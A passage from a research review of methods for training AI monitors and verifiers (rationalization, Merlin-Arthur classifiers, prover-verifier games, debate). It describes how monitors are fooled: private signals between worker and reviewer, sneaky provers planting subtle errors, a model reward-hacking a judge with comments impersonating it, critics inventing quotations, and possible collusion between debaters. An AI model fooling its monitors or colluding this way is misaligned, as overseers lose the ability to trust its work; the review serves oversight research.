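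The curve has this shape in general because the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in *p*, and taking the lowest of several straight lines at each value of *p* gives a concave curve, high in the middle and low at the ends. The paper's remedy adds a second predictor that receives all the sentences, weighted by how likely the selector is to pick them, and trains the selector to keep the two predictors' losses close. The second predictor can learn from sentences that the selector rarely picks.

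### High accuracy from random words

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that a predictor can do well in training even when the selector isn't trained to help it. The selector was trained to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little evidence of the correct label.

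The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns in the fragments. But in normal training, the selector learns from the predictor's loss on the training reviews, which would reward it for choosing meaningless fragments like these.

In one example, which the researchers admit they cherry-picked, the selector chose a single full stop from a positive review, and the predictor treated full stops as a sign of a positive label. To prevent this, they add a third network, the attacker, which selects words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. For instance, it can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor trains to give both labels equal probability when it sees the attacker's selection, so it learns not to treat a full stop as evidence for either label.

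In some tests, accuracy barely changed even though the selection of words improved. On hotel reviews about service, the standard pair predicted 97.5% of labels correctly, but its selected words had an F1 score of only 33.5 for overlap with the words people had marked as relevant. Adding the attacker raised the F1 score to 47.1, while accuracy fell to 97.0%.

Using stronger networks may not help. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that recent experiments with pre-trained language models as both selector and predictor have produced poor rationales. Liu and colleagues' comparisons fit this. On reviews of appearance, the 2016 method had an overlap score of 48.8 when built with small recurrent networks and 20.0 when built with the pre-trained model BERT, although the BERT figure comes from another study whose set-up may have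 differed.

### The same problem in code review

A coder and a reviewer could plausibly develop a private signal too. Suppose the coder writes longer comments when it is confident, and its confident programs pass the tests more often. A reviewer trained on the team's score could learn to approve programs with long comments and flag the rest. The two agents would rarely disagree, and the reviewer's verdicts would predict the test results well, even if it ignored the code itself. So agreement and high accuracy don't show that a monitor has checked the agent's work.

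A private signal could develop between agents that exchange text, even though no gradient passes between them. Yu and colleagues trained their selector with a policy-gradient method because they couldn't pass an ordinary gradient through its choice of words either.

The analogy is limited because the predictor has to assign a label, not flag anything. Its loss depends on the true label, so calling every review positive would give it a high loss, whereas a reviewer can lower its loss by approving programs with hidden faults. Degeneration is therefore not evidence that monitors drift towards approval.

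The selector can also read the whole review and work out the answer before choosing its words, which a coder often can't do. For example, a coder that doesn't know about leap years can't signal that its program mishandles them. A private signal can pass on only what the worker already knows, so a reviewer that relies on one is least useful when the worker is confidently wrong.

A builder can test for this by giving the reviewer programs with long comments and known faults. If the reviewer has been relying on the comments, it will approve the programs.

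### A second sender who tries to mislead

Wäldchen and colleagues build a similar test into training. Their system has three players, whose names come from the theory of interactive proofs and Arthurian legend. Merlin selects part of an input to help Arthur, the classifier, name the right class. Morgana selects part of an input to make Arthur name a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection and can answer "Don't know!". (An earlier design by Anil and colleagues, from 2021, gave both senders' roles to one prover.)

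Suppose Arthur has to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, all of which show both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know!" when it sees only sea or sky, and Merlin has to show part of the boat.

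*Completeness* and *soundness* measure how well this works. Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class from Morgana's.

The researchers compared training with and without Morgana on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 5, averaging over ten runs. They measured the error rate *P* and the uncertainty *H* about the digit that remains if one knows only that an image contains the selected pixels. They could estimate *H* because other images often contained the same few pixels. They then calculated the *cooperative information*, a lower bound on how much Merlin conveyed by the choice of pixels alone:

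max(0, *H* − [*H*_b(*P*) + *P* log₂(*C* − 1)]).

Here *C* is the number of classes and *H*_b(*P*) is the uncertainty about whether Arthur's answer is wrong. The part in square brackets is the most uncertainty that can remain when Arthur makes errors at rate *P*. For example, suppose the selected pixels leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the digit, but Arthur is wrong only 2% of the time. The bracket is then about 0.18 bits, so at least 1.32 bits must have come from Merlin's choice. (These numbers are invented.)

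Without Morgana, the error rate stayed low even when Merlin could show only a few pixels, which contained little information about the digit. The cooperative information rose to compensate. With Morgana, and with Arthur fooled less than 5% of the time, the cooperative information fell to zero even for small selections, and the error rate rose, as it should when Arthur has little evidence.

A second experiment gave Merlin an incentive to hide the real basis for a decision. Using census records, the researchers trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one item from each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could discriminate without seeing the person's sex. When the researchers required at least 90% soundness, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger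 penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

Those records left out marital status and family relationship, which are closely tied to sex. When the researchers put them back, Merlin mostly showed the family relationship, and accuracy under the larger penalty was 71%. Words such as "husband" do indicate a person's sex, so this wasn't a private code. An adversary can force Merlin to show informative evidence, but people still have to judge whether a decision should be based on it.

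### How far the guarantee goes

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove that high completeness and soundness imply informative selections. Define *precision* as the average chance that another input containing the same selected part belongs to the same class. Suppose there are two equally common classes, that Merlin fails on at most a share *e* of each, and that Morgana succeeds on at most a share *s*. Then

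precision ≥ 1 − *e* − *k*/(1 − *e* + *k*), where *k* = *κs*/*α*.

*α* is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses. If Morgana is a weak adversary, *α* is small and the guarantee is weak, because Arthur might resist Morgana and still be easy to fool.

The number *κ* is large when some features are spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. In the researchers' example, one class has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit only the two pictures with six objects. But each fish appears in one picture from each class, so seeing a particular fish is no evidence for either class.

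In that example *κ* is 6. If *e* and *s* are both 5% and *α* is 1, the lower bound on precision is 90% when *κ* is 1 but 71% when *κ* is 6. Nobody can calculate *κ* for most real data. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding such codes even where they exist.

The original experiments used simple data, and the method did badly on photographs. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, tried to fix this by having Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, an existing model first scores each image against a vocabulary of words, and each sender then picks 32 of them for Arthur to see. The table compares the two versions with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier:

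| Benchmark | ResNet-50 accuracy | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |

The pixel version's results show why soundness means little by itself, because Arthur could get perfect soundness by answering "Don't know!" to everything. The concept version does well on both measures. However, Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and don't measure precision in these experiments, partly because the exact concept scores rarely recur across photographs.

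*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin supplies helpful evidence and Morgana supplies misleading context. The model trains on context from both, with no indication of which one supplied it.

Morgana can expose a private code but may not expose a misleading pattern in the data. Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant detail, such as an object's colour, was correlated with the class during training but not in the final test. When every training scene followed the pattern, their system's accuracy on the simpler of two benchmarks fell by 5.2 points in the final test, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts. When about 5% of the training scenes broke the pattern, the falls were 0.7 and 2.3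 points. This is probably because Morgana can select only what is in a scene, so it can use the pattern to fool Arthur only if some training scenes break it.

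## Prover-verifier games: one side paid to persuade, the other to be right

Morgana exposes private codes by trying to mislead the classifier. A *prover-verifier game* gets a similar effect with a single sender, the prover, which always argues for the same answer whether or not it is true, while the verifier tries to give the right answer. The prover acts as the worker and the verifier as the monitor, but they no longer share a loss.

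*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted this idea from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trusted verifier with limited computing power. Completeness and soundness are all-or-nothing in that theory. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one.

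A prover can show that a sudoku has a solution by filling in the grid, and the verifier can check the result even if it could never have solved the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, no prover can fill in the grid correctly. Soundness is demanding because it must hold for every possible prover, including those the verifier never encountered in training.

### Two losses that agree only when the claim is true

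Suppose the verifier reads the prover's message and outputs "yes" with probability *p*. Its loss is −ln *p* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. The prover's loss is −ln *p* in both cases, because it is always trained to get a "yes".

| Claim | Chance of a yes | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| True | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| False | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
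| False | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

When the claim is true, the two losses are equal, so the prover gains by sending evidence that the verifier can use. When the claim is false, anything that lowers one loss raises the other. The prover then looks for the most convincing false evidence, and the verifier learns to reject it. A verifier that accepts every claim would have a very high loss on the false ones.

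### Why the order of moves matters

Opposed losses don't guarantee a good verifier. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players see the particular case. A strategy is a rule for handling any case, such as a network's parameters. If one player chooses first, it anticipates the other's best reply, and the other then makes that reply. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. If both choose at once, the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

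| Order of moves | Does every equilibrium give a complete and sound verifier? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before it sees the case (two versions) | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then the case | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, then verifier, then the case | No | Flood the zone |
| Verifier sees the case before choosing (four versions) | No | Trivial verifier |

A verifier that sees the case before choosing its strategy can choose "always say yes" when the claim is true and "always say no" when it is false. This *trivial verifier* has zero loss but hasn't learned to check anything. It amounts to fitting a new verifier to each labelled example.

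A small example shows why a prover might *flood the zone*, a term for the media strategy of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. The prover sees a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and argues that the number is 1. It can either always report the number truthfully or always send a blank. If it commits to the truth, the verifier learns to believe it and becomes certain of the answer whenever the number is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If it commits to blanks, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending nothing useful.

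This problem disappears when the verifier commits first. It can commit to accepting only valid proofs, and the prover then does best by supplying a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems, provided the verifier can choose a perfect checking rule. Any other rule leaves the verifier with some loss that it could remove by switching to a perfect one.

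If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, a good proof system is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. Neither player can fix this coordination problem alone.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues nevertheless used the simultaneous version, because training a verifier to anticipate the prover's replies takes much more computation. They updated the two networks in turn, then tested whether the finished verifier could withstand a prover that had adapted to it.

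### A shared loss with perfect labels

They also trained verifiers with a fully collaborative prover, one that supports whichever answer is true. This prover has the same loss as the verifier, so the comparison directly tests a shared loss against a partly opposed one. The labels are perfect in both conditions.

In the first task, the prover receives a 0 or a 1 and sends one of 16 symbols. The verifier receives only the symbol and has to identify the number. The prover can't send "1" when the number is 0, or "0" when the number is 1, but it can send any other symbol in either case. Therefore, only the symbol "1" proves that the number is 1.

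The second task uses 10-by-10 images made of red and blue pixels. Each image contains one plus sign, three pixels wide, and the verifier has to say whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover sends a message telling it where to look. The prover always argues that the plus is blue.

After training, the researchers froze each verifier and attacked it in two ways. In one, they trained the prover further to get a yes in every case. In the other, they replaced the prover with an optimiser that searched for the most persuasive message for each case.

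All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. The verifiers trained in the game had a precision of 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the other, where the optimiser chose the messages about images. Those trained with a collaborative prover had a precision of 0.0 in all four.

These "precision" figures must be specificity, which the paper also calls them: the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true, and with equal numbers of true and false claims, it can't be below 0.5 for a verifier that accepts every true one. The collaborative verifiers therefore accepted every false claim, and the game-trained ones accepted at most about 1% of them.

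Ordinary accuracy would not reveal this difference. A helpful prover might send "7" whenever the number is 1 and "12" whenever it is 0. A verifier that learns this code is always right, even though "7" proves nothing. Once the prover's goal changes, the prover can also send "7" when the number is 0. Anil and colleagues call such a clue the prover's "tell". It works like the private signals between a selector and a predictor.

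In the image task, the game-trained prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

This result qualifies the argument that a shared loss is harmless when it measures exactly the right thing. The collaborative verifier's loss depended only on whether its answers were correct, yet it could still lower that loss by learning to rely on its partner. So scoring a monitor for accuracy may not make it robust if the worker never tries to mislead it. A reviewer that relies on its coder's habits may do well until the builder replaces the coder or trains it to win approval.

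The experiments used tiny networks on tasks where a perfect check exists. For the image task, Anil and colleagues reported the best of four training runs. Because the verifier's performance fluctuated, they used the point in training when it resisted attack best. The results show that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not that it does so reliably.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines prover-verifier games in general terms and requires that the provers' and verifiers' objectives not be fully aligned. Some change in behaviour must lower a verifier's loss without lowering a prover's. A worker and monitor that share one loss cannot meet this condition. The definition also requires that the deciding verifier do best by giving the true answer, that the verifiers be unable to solve the problem alone, and that any prover be able to solve it.

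### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) scaled the game up to language models solving grade-school math problems. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning easy for a person or a weaker model to check. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text.

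A solution to a mathematics problem contains its own answer, so the prover can't just argue that the answer is yes. Instead, one large model plays two roles under different prompts. Both roles earn a reward for convincing the verifier, the *helpful* prover with correct solutions and the *sneaky* prover with incorrect ones.

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
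2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier. Its new solutions then join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Both models restart from their original parameters in every round, so only the verifier's examples change. A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example in the next.

The mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In an early solution, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In a later one, it calculated how much paint a flat needed. It correctly added up the area to 1,150 square feet, then divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from the mistake.

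The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, to attack each round's verifier. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

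The design of the prover's reward mattered a lot, and the version that worked best put persuasion first. Any solution that the verifier scored below average earned −1. A solution that scored above average earned its score if its correctness matched the prover's role, and lost that amount if it didn't. Another version, which put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't match the role, worked worse. This was probably because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, and the verifier could learn the style instead of checking the mathematics.

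To examine this, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the two provers' solutions apart. Under the persuasion-first reward, it distinguished them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to guessing throughout the last. Under the correctness-first reward, the solutions remained easy to tell apart. Such a difference in style is another clue to which prover wrote a solution, and it can arise even when the verifier faces an adversary throughout training.

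The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, using the same model as prover and verifier would be a bad choice for this game.

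### Whether people could check the solutions

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. The judges saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and didn't learn whether their judgements were right.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

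This is encouraging, because nobody trained the prover on human judgements. The evidence that the same tricks fool people and small models is weaker. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot with ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

Training for legibility through the game also raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

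Newer models also show some tension between being accurate and being easy to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models the beginning of each one and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for helping weaker ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third on accuracy and ranked first for helping, which shows that a model can be accurate and still produce reasoning that weaker models can follow.

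### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model found the answer and another explained it. Kim and Lee tested a version they call the *decoupled* game. They train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it. A *faithful translator* rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. A *sneaky translator* writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

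The translator can't make the system much less accurate, because its job is to keep the solver's answer. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, which a good verifier should reject. The training reward then penalises the most convincing versions, which should help stop the faithful translator from becoming a second sneaky one.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the systems had these accuracies:

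| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which nearly eliminated the tax. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

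The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Its shortfall was also 35 points, compared with 20 in the original experiment.

The bigger gap in the evidence is whether the translations are more legible. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check them more accurately. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also avoid the tax. "Faithful" means only that the final answers match, so the translation may justify the answer in a way that has little to do with how the solver reached it. That is acceptable for checking the answer, but not for learning how the solver works.

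### Questions, cross-examination and the worst case

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions, as a reviewer might ask a coder to explain a particular line. They compare protocols by the problems a verifier could in theory check with their help. Each complexity class in this table contains those in the rows above it:

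| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Two, opposed | One message | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several messages | PSPACE |
| Version with two provers | Two, with the same loss | Several messages | NEXP |

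NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. The two provers in the last row share a loss with each other but not with the verifier. They can't communicate while the verifier questions them, so it can check their answers against each other for contradictions, as police do with two suspects in separate rooms. A shared loss among workers is much less of a problem when the monitor has a separate objective.

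Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the original theory. The proof that equilibria give good verifiers requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim. If the verifier can make mistakes, an equilibrium may be useless as a proof system, because the original losses are averages over cases. In their counterexample, one true claim is so common that the verifier lowers its average loss by accepting most claims, including false ones. A reviewer whose coder is nearly always right has a similar incentive to approve most code, including code that is wrong.

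Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to score the worst case. Let *C* be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim, and *S* its highest error rate on any false one. The verifier's loss is *C* + *S*, and the prover's is *C* − *S*. A verifier that accepts claims at random with probability *q* has *C* = 1 − *q* and *S* = *q*, so the sum is always 1, even if it accepts everything. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if *C* + *S* is below 1. They prove that the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits first.

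They then tested the protocols on code checking, using human-written solutions to Python challenges. A model inserted a subtle bug into some of the solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Both models trained for eight rounds on transcripts of successful exchanges.

Every protocol modestly improved accuracy over training the verifier alone. The two protocols Hammond and Adam-Day introduced, in which the verifier questions either one or two provers, did best, with gains of around 11%. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

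Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone rarely accepted a program to begin with, and training made it accept even fewer, because only exchanges with a correct verdict went into the training data and most of those were rejections. The researchers later replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true label during training. This made the lone verifier much more accurate and improved the worst-case results of every protocol.

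The experiment doesn't fully test the theory either, because the models trained on sampled exchanges rather than on the worst-case loss.

### Labels and a strong enough adversary

All these methods train the verifier on correct labels. Anil and colleagues knew every answer because they generated their tasks, and the mathematics experiments used problems with known answers. In the code experiment, the researchers kept an inserted bug only if it made the program fail at least one test, so the verifier learned to find faults that tests can catch.

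The game doesn't solve the problem of hidden faults if the labels come from the tests that miss them. Code with a leap-year fault that passes every test would be labeled correct, so the verifier would learn to accept it and a sneaky coder would get no reward for writing it. The game changes the training objectives of the prover and verifier, but it can't supply information missing from the labels.

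As with training on old bug reports, though, the labels may be needed only during training. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility would carry over to subjects without known answers, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this hope.

The adversary also has to be strong enough to find the verifier's weaknesses. Soundness must hold against every prover, but training exposes the verifier only to the attacks that one prover discovers. Tests with untrained adversaries provide even less assurance. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instructed one language model to defend wrong answers and used a second as the verifier. The verifier rejected most of these defences, but a prover trained against it could well persuade it more often.

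Questioning the prover doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a method in which one model questions another and then accepts or rejects its answer, with no further training for either model. The prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and the verifier may miss valid challenges or reject answers without good reason. Zhang and colleagues report that, on two sets of hard questions, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

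Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train powerful models to mislead weaker ones, and that the same skill could be used to manipulate people. A developer who trains a sneaky prover needs to keep it away from users, which is harder when the helpful prover has the same parameters, as in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues.

For some computations, a verifier can be sound by design, without labels or a trained adversary. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier return the prover to a saved state and ask it another question, so the prover's answers can't depend on earlier questions. The verifier also checks a small random sample of the judgements behind the result. This works against any prover that the verifier can rewind, but the computation must be precisely specified, which a request to write a good program is not, and its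 output must be able to survive a few wrong judgements.

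## Debate: opponents paid to expose each other's errors

A prover-verifier game needs correct labels to train its verifier, but *debate* is meant for questions whose answers nobody can label. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue before a judge, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The system needs the debate only during training, and afterwards it can give its answer directly.

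The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. Debater A writes a large change to a program, and debater B objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. A defends the function by tracing it step by step. B disputes one step, a call to a library, and A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

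In this example, A is the worker, and B and the judge are monitors. B tries to get A's answer rejected, and the judge tries to give the right verdict.

### Why exposing a flaw pays

Suppose B has noticed a flaw in A's answer. The judge accepts the answer with probability 0.9 if B stays silent and 0.2 if B exposes the flaw. B earns 1 if the judge rejects the answer and −1 if the judge accepts it. Exposing the flaw then earns B 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and silence earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If instead A and B each earned 1 for an accepted answer, exposing the flaw would earn B 0.2 on average and silence would earn 0.9.

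With opposed rewards, B also gains by attacking a sound answer. Suppose an invented flaw lowers the chance of acceptance from 0.9 to 0.7. B's expected reward is then −0.4 if it invents the flaw and −0.8 if it stays silent. Because B is rewarded for objections that work, whether or not they are true, it may learn to object to everything.

This can still train A well. Without B, the judge in this example accepts sound and flawed answers equally often, so A earns 0.8 either way. When B always objects, A earns 0.4 for a sound answer and −0.6 for a flawed one. Training therefore pushes A to avoid flaws, as long as B's objections sway the judge more when the flaws are real than when they are invented.

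Irving and colleagues argue against rewarding both debaters for honesty because there is no ready definition of honesty to score. Debaters rewarded this way could collude by making false statements that sound consistent.

### The judge's own objective

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge on labelled images to recognise a digit from a few random pixels, then stopped training it. In each debate, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Both players were search algorithms rather than trained networks. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates.

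Lying players succeeded most often when they claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing. Rewarding a debater for exposing a flaw does little good if the rules keep the debater from showing the evidence.

Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require knowing the right answers during the game, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Training the judge on an approval-based score would be worse, because a judge that earned 1 for every accepted answer would learn to accept everything. B would then earn −1 whether or not it exposed flaws, so training would not teach it to look for them.

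A judge trained to predict test results would have the same blind spot as a verifier trained on them in a prover-verifier game. It would dismiss objections about faults the tests miss, so debater B would learn to stop raising such objections.

### Training against a frozen judge

Early experiments with language models often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories. The judge, which they trained separately, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate.

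*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found benefits from debate in 2024 when the judge couldn't see the evidence, while Kenton and colleagues found weak benefits or none when it could. When the judge can't see the evidence, though, a debater can help just by finding the right quotation.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is a stronger test, because the judge could see the whole problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they never updated and that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model played both debaters, A and B, using the same parameters. A wrote a solution, B criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether A's final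 answer was correct. A's reward was the share *r* of votes in its favour, and B's was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

They compared this with training A against the judge without an opponent, and with training A on the true answers:

| Source of A's reward | A's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

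Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but the larger benefit appeared later in training. Without an opponent, A's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, because A had learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that impersonated it. About 90% of A's solutions did something like this by 30% of the way through training. With debate, A didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. Some of this stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted half of each batch to B.

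B behaved much as one would expect from the payoffs. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it mixed valid criticism with quibbles about the problem's wording. Training on the reward also led A to disregard prompts to give wrong answers.

B learned to exploit the judge as well. When the researchers set no limit on the length of critiques, B wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. Their blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that A's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may also stop B from explaining a subtle error.

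The researchers accept that B may lie, because they keep only A's first answer after training. The experiment therefore produced a better worker but not necessarily a better monitor. A code reviewer that objects to nearly everything is as uninformative as one that approves everything. The researchers also warn that debate works only if both models try to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

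When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, B often made up quotations from A's solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting A reply to the critique kept the judge accurate for longer. With this reply, A's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached in the shorter debate with the normal judge.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller model and easier mathematics, also using a weaker model as the judge. According to the DeepMind researchers, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. So debate can improve the proposer even while the judge's verdicts get worse.

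Evidence conflicts on whether B needs training. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training A alone. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic was usually enough. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with an untrained judge. This selection replaced training for both sides, imitating some of its pressure with less compute.

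On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques had no measurable further benefit. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small effect. Selection also can't teach a critic habits that work across many problems, and teaching those habits may be the main benefit of training.

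### Whether the judge can use the argument

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge an answer. They didn't train the judges or the debaters. The critic could agree with the answer, so it was more like a reviewer than an opponent. They compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which one model defends its answer unchallenged.

The experiments covered five pairings of a debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairings, the critic raised the macro F1 of the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

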